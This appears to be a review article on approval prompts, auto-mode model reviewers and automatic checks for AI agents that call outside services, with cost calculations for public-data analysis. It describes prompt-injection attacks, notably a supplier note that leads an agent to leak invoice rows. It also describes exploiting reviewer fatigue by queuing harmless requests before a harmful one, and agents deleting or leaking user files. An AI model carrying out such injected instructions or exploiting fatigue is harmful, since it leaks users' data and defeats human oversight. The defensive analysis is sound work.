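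People didn't always stick to their own earlier answers either. Before the simulated day, Yan asked the participants about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone with an "Ask me first" rule had answered "Never" to such a question and later got a prompt for the matching action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have reconsidered or not been paying attention.

The simulation put no real money or privacy at risk, and a session took only about 11 minutes. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. Without these people, the differences were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points. Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so a user's sense of control isn't a good guide to how much an approval step protects them.

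### When the prompt leaves out the reason to refuse

A person can read a prompt carefully and still approve a harmful call, because the prompt may not contain the fact that makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the individual invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows where the contents came from can see the problem.

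Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt shows | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
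| The user's original instructions and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

For the invoices, the fullest prompt states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. It doesn't state that this is a violation, so the user still has to compare the action with the original instructions.

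Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. The further drop in harmful approvals, from 32.5% to 24.2%, may be chance. After adjustment, the estimated drop was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. Stating the combined effect made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two detailed prompts.

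These results favour the kind of prompt that Gyawali and colleagues propose for NaSh, which would trace private data and describe each call in words. But at 33 seconds each, the 40 prompts for a data service that returns its records page by page would take a user 22 minutes. Even with the best prompt, people approved a quarter of the harmful requests, in a test where half of all requests were harmful. A user who sees only one harmful request a month may look less closely.

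Coding agents often give the user much less information for judging a call. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents that had damaged or leaked files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The user's review of approval prompts contributed to 105 of these, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run. In another case, the coding agent Codex wanted to replace one word in a file. Its prompt showed a long line of chained commands and included an option to never be asked again about the editing command among them.

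Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that prompts users about a command's effect on files rather than the command itself. If a program tries to read the user's SSH key, the prompt names that file, whichever command started the program. YoloFS holds changes to files for review at the end, so users don't have to approve each one beforehand. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS, and users had fewer prompts to answer. But it covers only files, not calls to outside services.

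### Approving by habit

In a much larger share of Zhong and colleagues' reports, 80 of the 105, the user had switched the agent to a mode that approves everything without asking, often called "YOLO mode". Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the number of prompts users would otherwise face, which can reach hundreds in one session. One user turned off a protection against deletion so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

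The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely post about an approval prompt that worked. Many of the 290 also had other causes, including mistakes by the model (168) and failures in the program that runs the agent's tools (218).

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use such agents at work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that prompts defeated the point of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their care in such surveys, so the share who read carefully is probably below 48%.

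The respondents' caution also depended on the type of request. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, while 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. Being less wary of reads makes sense for files on one's own machine, but it's a poor habit for calls to outside services, where a read can leak data too. Most respondents (62%) would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but an archive request with a customer's name in its address wouldn't look like a request for sensitive data.

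Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Neither rate proves that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the proposed actions if the other 3% were bad.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request among harmless ones. The blog Hyrax describes one such test that Anthropic used to support its case for fewer prompts. The testers caught a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 attempts, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and cites this as a sign that people read a plan more carefully than a single step. That may be right, though people can reject a plan because it's poor rather than dangerous.

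These figures are second-hand and come from a company with an interest in defending its product. Still, it is reasonable to expect testers to catch fewer commands than Yan's participants did. Yan described each action in plain language, and seven of the 18 were unwanted, whereas a programmer has to recognise one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones.

Fatigue doesn't explain all of the missed calls. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, and those who answered ten blocked no more than those who answered 18.

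### A model in which more prompts let more through

If people do tire, asking about every call may be worse than asking about some of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a mathematical model of a reviewer. The model is a simulation, not a study of people. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ prompts is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here *r* is the chance that the reviewer catches a risky action, and *C* is the number of prompts they can handle before they tire. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every risky action in the first 25 prompts. Each further prompt lowers the chance by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

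Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which should have been blocked or sent to a person. Software scored each action's risk, asked the simulated reviewer about any that scored above a threshold and let the rest run, so a lower threshold meant asking more often.

| Prompts before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to ask about | Risky actions let through at that share | Risky actions let through when asking about everything |
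|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result follows from the fatigue assumption, under which each prompt about a harmless action uses up attention that the reviewer needs for a harmful one later. Real people may recover after a break, or miss most dangerous commands from the start, as Anthropic's testers did. So the table supports the general idea that prompts can reduce a reviewer's attention to later ones, but it isn't a reliable basis for setting a threshold.

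An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by having the agent make many harmless requests before the harmful one. In Turan's simulation, when the software asked for approval of 88% of routine actions, a harmful action that followed 50 routine ones was approved 40% of the time. When the software asked for approval of 26%, the attack began to work only after about 100 routine actions.

Turan also found that it's hard to say which actions a reviewer should refuse. A language model played three reviewers, who judged the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

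### Which calls deserve a prompt?

Waghmare and Sufi also used their 2,158 recorded runs to compare rules for choosing which calls need a prompt. For each call, they worked out whether a given rule would have stopped the agent and prompted a person. The session guard in the table is their own software, which becomes stricter about possible leaks once an agent has read any data.

| When the software asks | Prompts in the 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions that trigger a prompt |
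|---|---|---|
| Before severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Before every change | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Session guard, with web reads as possible leaks | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |
| Session guard, with web reads as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 18 of 29 |

The guard's whole advantage over a rule that asks before every change comes from the 11 attacks that needed only a web read. If web reads count as ordinary reads, the guard misses all 11 and does no better than that rule.

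All 11 extra attack actions came from a simulated workplace that uses Slack. In the 21 harmless runs there, the guard produced 47 prompts, 38% more than the 34 that the rule about changes would have produced. It produced four fewer prompts than the rule in another simulated office and the same number everywhere else, for a net nine extra prompts across the harmless runs.

Asking only about severe actions would avoid more than 800 prompts, but it would miss 20 of the 29 attack actions. The guard would have let only 119 of the 770 harmless tasks that agents originally completed go through without a prompt.

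The replay also doesn't measure how users would answer the prompts. Over all 2,158 runs, the guard would have asked 2,669 times, so the 29 known attack actions would make up about one prompt in 92. If users refused those 29 at the 59.6% rate of Yan's per-action group, they would stop about 17. At the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, they would stop about four. Neither rate comes from these tasks, but the difference between stopping 17 attack actions and stopping four matters more than the gain from 18 to 29 prompts.

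### Letting a model review the calls

Anthropic has responded to approval fatigue by removing most of the approval prompts. According to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users could previously avoid the prompts by configuring a sandbox, which takes work to maintain, or by switching off every permission check, which is usually unsafe. In auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions instead.

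Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. Sessions started through `claude -p`, the command for running Claude Code from a script, still begin in manual mode.

In the test that Hyrax describes, the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on. Anthropic claims that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. That seems plausible for this kind of command, but people catch only about one in seven of them, so a reviewer could beat people without being very good.

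The 89% figure also doesn't measure how often the reviewer blocks harmless commands by mistake, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Yan cites a separate test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

Software can also review calls without using a language model to judge them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent used to make each new file, and checks each outgoing call against the user's restrictions. Of 120 staged violations, it flagged 107, missed seven and reported missing information for six. It raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless calls.

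In tests with two small language models, they then let the monitor block any call that it flagged or couldn't judge. Without blocking, the agents carried out harmful actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs. With blocking, those counts fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. When the monitor had an incomplete record of the agent's actions, it caught 51 of 80 violations that spanned several steps, compared with 69 when the record was complete.

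Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software block the clear cases and pass the unclear ones to a person, noting what information is missing. That person would need to refuse unwanted actions more often than Yan's participants, who approved 46% of those that the automated reviewer had passed to them.

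## When is approval better than full automation for public-data analysis?

No published study seems to have compared approval with full automation for public-data analysis. Yan compared ways of supervising an assistant's errands, and Hossain and colleagues compared approval prompts with each other. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of how researchers test AI on data science, found that most studies examine either assistants that carry out a person's instructions or agents that work alone, and that few examine anything in between. An analyst choosing between approval and full automation can look at how automated systems handle outside calls, then estimate whether a person's approval would add enough to be worthwhile.

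### How automated systems limit outside calls

*PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) describes a system that answers questions such as "How many adults have high blood pressure in the US?" from open data. One agent clarifies the question, a second finds a dataset on a site such as data.gov, a third writes and runs the analysis, and a fourth writes a report. The system keeps copies of the datasets it downloads. Each analysis program starts afresh in an isolated environment with the data already loaded, so nothing carries over from one program to the next.

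This separation is useful because the analysis code doesn't need the network. But the isolation Montazeri and colleagues describe covers imported software and lasting changes, not network access. The environment includes pandas, which can load a file from a web address, so an operator would still have to block network access.

PublicAgent asks the user to confirm the wording of the question. For example, it might propose replacing "adults" with "individuals aged 18 and older". The system builds its search terms from the confirmed question, so a user could notice a customer's name in it before the search goes out.

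Montazeri and colleagues tested the system with five language models on 50 questions. Another language model scored the reports from 1 to 10, and the averages ranged from 4.7 to 8.2. These scores measure only the quality of the reports, not whether their answers were correct. Even the factual consistency score reflected only whether a report contradicted itself or made unsupported claims.

*Analytica* (Cheng, Richardson and Chin, 2026) describes a system that forecasts political events and financial markets by splitting each forecast into smaller claims. In one version, agents test the claims by writing code in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and notes. The notebook runs in a sandbox, and the agent requests outside data through a single function connected to a proxy. The proxy offers five main data services with 163 operations between them.

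The proxy is meant to keep the experiment fair by withholding data from after the forecast date, so that the agent can't look up the outcome. Cheng and colleagues don't describe any check for private information in the requests, although the proxy, as the single exit for requests, would be a good place for one. The operator would also have to stop the agent's code from opening its own connections, because the proxy runs in the same notebook as that code.

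On 736 forecasting tasks, the notebook version chose the best option 70.1% of the time, cost $1.36 on average and took about 14 minutes. A version built on OpenAI's web research agent reached 71.1% but cost $14.10 and took 30 minutes. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy, stability, cost and time, but not safety.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program that allows, refuses or asks about each call an agent makes. In one example, a user asks questions about data on their own machine. The operator can let the agent run ordinary analysis commands in its working folder, require approval for broader commands and forbid changes to the source data. The full dataset can stay on the machine, but if the language model runs on someone else's servers, any rows the agent reads into its context are still sent there.

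Another of the paper's examples is a digest that an agent writes on a schedule, with nobody available to answer a prompt. The operator fixes the agent's permissions and the maximum number of steps in advance. The agent must end its answer with a line in a set format so other software can check whether the agent finished. If Agentao blocks a call the agent needs, the run fails and the scheduler can alert someone.

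Jin and colleagues report no measurements, so their examples show what an operator can configure, not how well it works. Agentao's read-only mode might not stop a leak, because it blocks tools that change something, and a tool that fetches web pages may count as read-only. The operator would then need a separate rule for that tool.

None of these limits would catch the missing filter in the weather script. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, address mistakes of that kind with a data analysis system called ACID-Agent. It works in cycles:

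1. The agent explores the data with code that only reads, and summarises what it finds.
2. It writes and runs one step of the analysis.
3. A small language model estimates how well the evidence supports important choices, such as which rows to filter out. The system also looks for execution errors and has a language model review the step.
4. If the step passes, the system keeps its results. If not, the system leaves the failed attempt out of the agent's files and memory, and the agent tries again.

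If the exploration turned up the 999 readings, this process might catch the missing filter.

Sun and colleagues tested ACID-Agent on KramaBench, which has 104 tasks that draw on 1,700 data files. With the model Qwen3.5, ACID-Agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code. With GLM-5.2, a stronger model, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%. On the benchmark's environmental tasks, ACID-Agent's score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when the researchers let failed attempts affect later steps. These results measure the quality of the analysis. The researchers want such systems to roll back or compensate for outside actions when a task fails, but they didn't test this.

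### Checks that could replace a prompt

Developers could add several automatic checks to any of these systems, though each has gaps:

| Check | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted hosts | Requests to any other site | Private details in a request to a permitted site |
| Read-only credential | Changes and deletions in the user's account | Leaks and charges |
| Spending cap | Charges above a set total | Leaks, and waste below the cap |
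| Local snapshot of the data | Repeated downloads, and results that change when the archive does | Anything wrong with the first download |
| Test of whether an address is already public | Private details in the address | What the choice of a public address reveals |

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how ChatGPT tests whether an address is public. A separate program with no access to users' conversations records the addresses it finds on the web. Before an agent opens an address automatically, ChatGPT checks for an exact match in that record. If there is one, the address existed independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise, ChatGPT directs the agent to another site or warns the user.

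OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. A link to a trusted site may redirect the agent to an untrusted one, and checking only the first address would miss the redirect. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, which can teach people to click through them. In the rare cases where a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation, OpenAI either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

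This test suits web pages better than data services. A search program may well have found a file that the weather archive links to, but it probably hasn't recorded a query address such as `/daily?station=1042&date=2017-02-14`. A data service can have millions of these addresses, and few appear as links, so the software would warn about nearly every query, including harmless ones.

For a data service, the developer could instead check the form of each request. A rule might accept only a station number from the archive's public list and a valid date. This would block the `note` parameter with Ingrid Dahl's name, but it would let through the date of her fall, which looks like any other date.

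A spending cap has to work before a query runs. The software can allow a query only if

spent + reserved + estimate ≤ cap

where "reserved" is the estimated cost of queries that are still running. Suppose the cap is $20, the agent has spent $15, and it starts two $4 queries at once. If the software ignores reservations, both queries pass and the total reaches $23. The software also has to keep the total outside the agent's checkpoint, or restoring the agent would erase the record of what it had spent.

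A person can set such limits for a whole series of calls. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. Before the agent starts, the operator sees one panel showing the samples it may use, the objective, the method and the maximum number of injections into the instrument. Once the operator approves, software checks every submission against these limits without asking again. This would also work for a data analysis with a limit in dollars or gigabytes.

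### Delay, privacy and repeatability

An approval prompt adds little delay if someone is there to answer it. With the batching that Gyawali and colleagues propose, the weather script needs two prompts, which might take a minute to answer in a job whose download lasts nearly two hours. But if the second prompt appears after the user has gone home, the script waits until morning. Automation is therefore much better for scheduled work, provided that the software rejects calls outside its limits instead of waiting for an answer.

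*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, lets users choose how much to supervise its agent, from a setting where it only proposes changes to one where it never asks for approval. By default, the agent may edit the user's project files without asking but needs approval to submit a workflow, the series of computing jobs that make up an analysis. It never needs approval for read-only actions, such as inspecting logs and documentation, though this rule suits the user's own logs better than an outside archive.

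The case for approval is strongest when a call could disclose sensitive information, because a person may know that a date or place is sensitive even if no rule says so. But software can check all 15,000 download addresses in the weather task, while a person would look at only a few.

Automatic checking also costs money. ACID-Agent ran more than twice as many code steps per task as Claude Code. This raised the average cost from $0.08 to $0.10 with Qwen3.5, and from $0.12 to $0.61 with GLM-5.2. But an approval prompt wouldn't replace this checking, because the checking concerns the analysis rather than the calls.

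Neither approval nor automation makes an analysis repeatable. Over three runs of the environmental tasks, ACID-Agent's scores for the same task typically varied by about 19 points, compared with 31 for Claude Code. Saving the script and the data makes the results more consistent. A system that asks for approval should also save the user's decisions, because the same script gives different results if someone approves all five years on Monday but only 2015 on Thursday.

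### When does a prompt pay for itself?

A simple calculation shows when a prompt is worth its cost. All the figures here are invented unless the text attributes them to a study. Suppose each prompt covers one batch of calls and costs $0.50 of the user's time, which is about 33 seconds at $55 an hour. One batch in 1,000 is harmful, and the reviewer refuses 60% of harmful batches. Let *c* be the cost of a prompt, *p* the share of batches that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the reviewer refuses, and *H* the average harm from a harmful batch. The prompt pays for itself if

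*p* × *r* × *H* > *c*

so the break-even harm is

*H* = *c* / (*p* × *r*) = $0.50 / (0.001 × 0.6) ≈ $833

If a harmful batch does less than $833 of damage on average, the user would lose less by letting everything through. Damage here means the loss that remains after any undo or refund, so a $2,000 charge that the provider refunds in full hardly counts.

The reviewer will also refuse some harmless batches. If they refuse a share *f* of these, and each wrong refusal costs *w* in lost work, the break-even harm becomes

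*H* = (*c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *w*) / (*p* × *r*)

The result changes a great deal with each figure:

| Change to the example | Break-even harm |
|---|---|
| None | $833 |
| A prompt costs $0.10 | $167 |
| A prompt costs $2 | $3,333 |
| One batch in 100 is harmful | $83 |
| One batch in 10,000 is harmful | $8,333 |
| The reviewer refuses 90% of harmful batches | $556 |
| The reviewer refuses 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers | $3,676 |
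| The reviewer also refuses 5% of harmless batches, at $20 each | $2,498 |

Wrong refusals can cost far more than the approval prompts. With the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' test, people refused 14.2% of harmless requests. If each wrong refusal costs $20, that rate would raise the break-even harm to about $5,560. People may refuse fewer harmless requests in ordinary work, where harmful ones are rarer.

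An average can also hide a rare disaster. If 99 of every 100 harmful batches cost $100 each and the other costs $100,000, the average is $1,099. Prompts would then be worthwhile at the original figures, even though all but one of those batches cost less than the break-even $833. But this assumes that the reviewer refuses the disastrous batch as often as the others.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how quickly reviewers approve proposals and how often they refuse them. It also recommends giving reviewers incorrect test proposals, which the software blocks even if the reviewer approves them. If the approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings suggest.

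Even a direct test leaves some uncertainty. If a reviewer refuses 30 of 50 test batches, the true refusal rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%, which puts the break-even harm between about $690 and $1,080. The share of harmful batches is harder to measure because they are rare. An operator who has seen none in 1,000 still can't rule out a rate of three in 1,000.

#### Asking about fewer batches

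Automatic checks stop some harmful batches before a person sees them, so the reviewer has fewer left to catch. If the checks stop 90%, only about one remaining batch in 10,000 is harmful, and asking about every batch pays off only if the loss from a harmful one exceeds roughly $8,333. The harmful batches that remain may also be harder to recognise. If the reviewer refuses only 30% of them, the threshold doubles to nearly $17,000.

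The software could instead use its checks to decide when to ask. Suppose it flags 20 batches in 1,000, and these include the harmful one 80% of the time. If the average harm is $1,000, the two approaches compare as follows:

| | Ask about all 1,000 batches | Ask about the 20 flagged batches |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of prompts | $500 | $10 |
| Expected harm prevented | $600 | $480 |
| Net benefit | $100 | $470 |

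Asking about everything prevents more harm but is worth much less overall. At these figures, it would be the better choice only if the average harm were above about $4,100, because the extra 980 prompts cost $490 and prevent 12% of that harm.

### Three cases

#### A fixed public download

Suppose an office runs the weather script every working day to update a local table. The requests contain no private data, the archive charges nothing, and the software limits the script to five folders, 20,000 files and 100 GB. The most likely harm is wasted time or a temporary block by the archive. If that harm costs $50, asking for approval before every run isn't worthwhile under any of the variations in the first table.

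One approval before the first run still makes sense, mainly because the user may not expect an 82 GB download. If the script makes the same mistake every time, a single $0.50 prompt gives the user a chance to stop it, while prompts on 250 working days would cost $125. The user should approve the script again if someone changes it or widens its limits.

The office can then automate the downloads and the analysis. If the script also posts its results to the team channel, the office needs to decide separately whether to require approval for that message.

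#### A query built from private records

The insurer's agent looks up the weather on the day a customer fell, so its request can reveal something about the claim. Suppose a leak of medical details would cost $30,000 and the other figures keep their original values. An approval prompt then costs $0.50 per batch and prevents $18 of expected harm. Even if the reviewer refused only 13.6% of harmful batches, the prompt would prevent about $4 of expected harm per batch.

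Approval is clearly better here than sending every request unchecked. But a reviewer who refuses 60% of the leaks lets through the other 40%, which leaves an expected loss of $12 per batch. The insurer can do much better by keeping private records out of the request altogether:

1. The user chooses a region and a range of years broad enough not to identify a claim.
2. The agent downloads all the weather data for them before it has access to any claims.
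3. The software closes the network.
4. The agent opens the claims file and looks up the dates in the local copy.

The agent can download a snapshot of the archive and look up claims in it locally without any approval prompts. The snapshot can also be used to repeat the analysis, and looking up another 200 claims sends nothing to the archive. The network has to stay closed until the software has cleared the claims from the agent's context and working files. If the language model runs on an outside server, the agent should write the lookup script without seeing the claims, and the script should run locally.

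If the public data is too large to download, or the service only answers individual queries, the software should block any request that contains a value from the claims file until a person approves it. The approval prompt should show the actual value and its source, such as "14 February 2017, from `claims.csv`". There is no legitimate reason to send a customer's name to a weather archive, so the software should refuse such a request without asking the user.

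#### A paid query service

Suppose an agent searches a 2 TiB public table on BigQuery, which charges $6.25 per TiB after the first TiB, which is free, and the user caps spending at $20. The first full scan costs $6.25 and the second $12.50, for a total of $18.75. The software refuses the third because it would raise the total to $31.25.

The cap limits the possible loss from charges to $20, so asking the user to approve every query isn't worthwhile at the original figures. It makes more sense to ask once, when the agent reaches the cap. By then the user can see the first results and decide whether another $12.50 is justified. If nobody is available, the agent should stop and save what it has found.

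The cap could also stop a useful analysis overnight. Saving the relevant rows in a smaller table reduces this risk, but an agent with a read-only credential can't do that unless it downloads the rows. The user may therefore need to let the agent write to one separate storage area.

A cheap query can still reveal a lot. If the agent includes a customer's address in a search of public property records, the cap does not prevent that disclosure, and the query needs the same treatment as the insurer's request.
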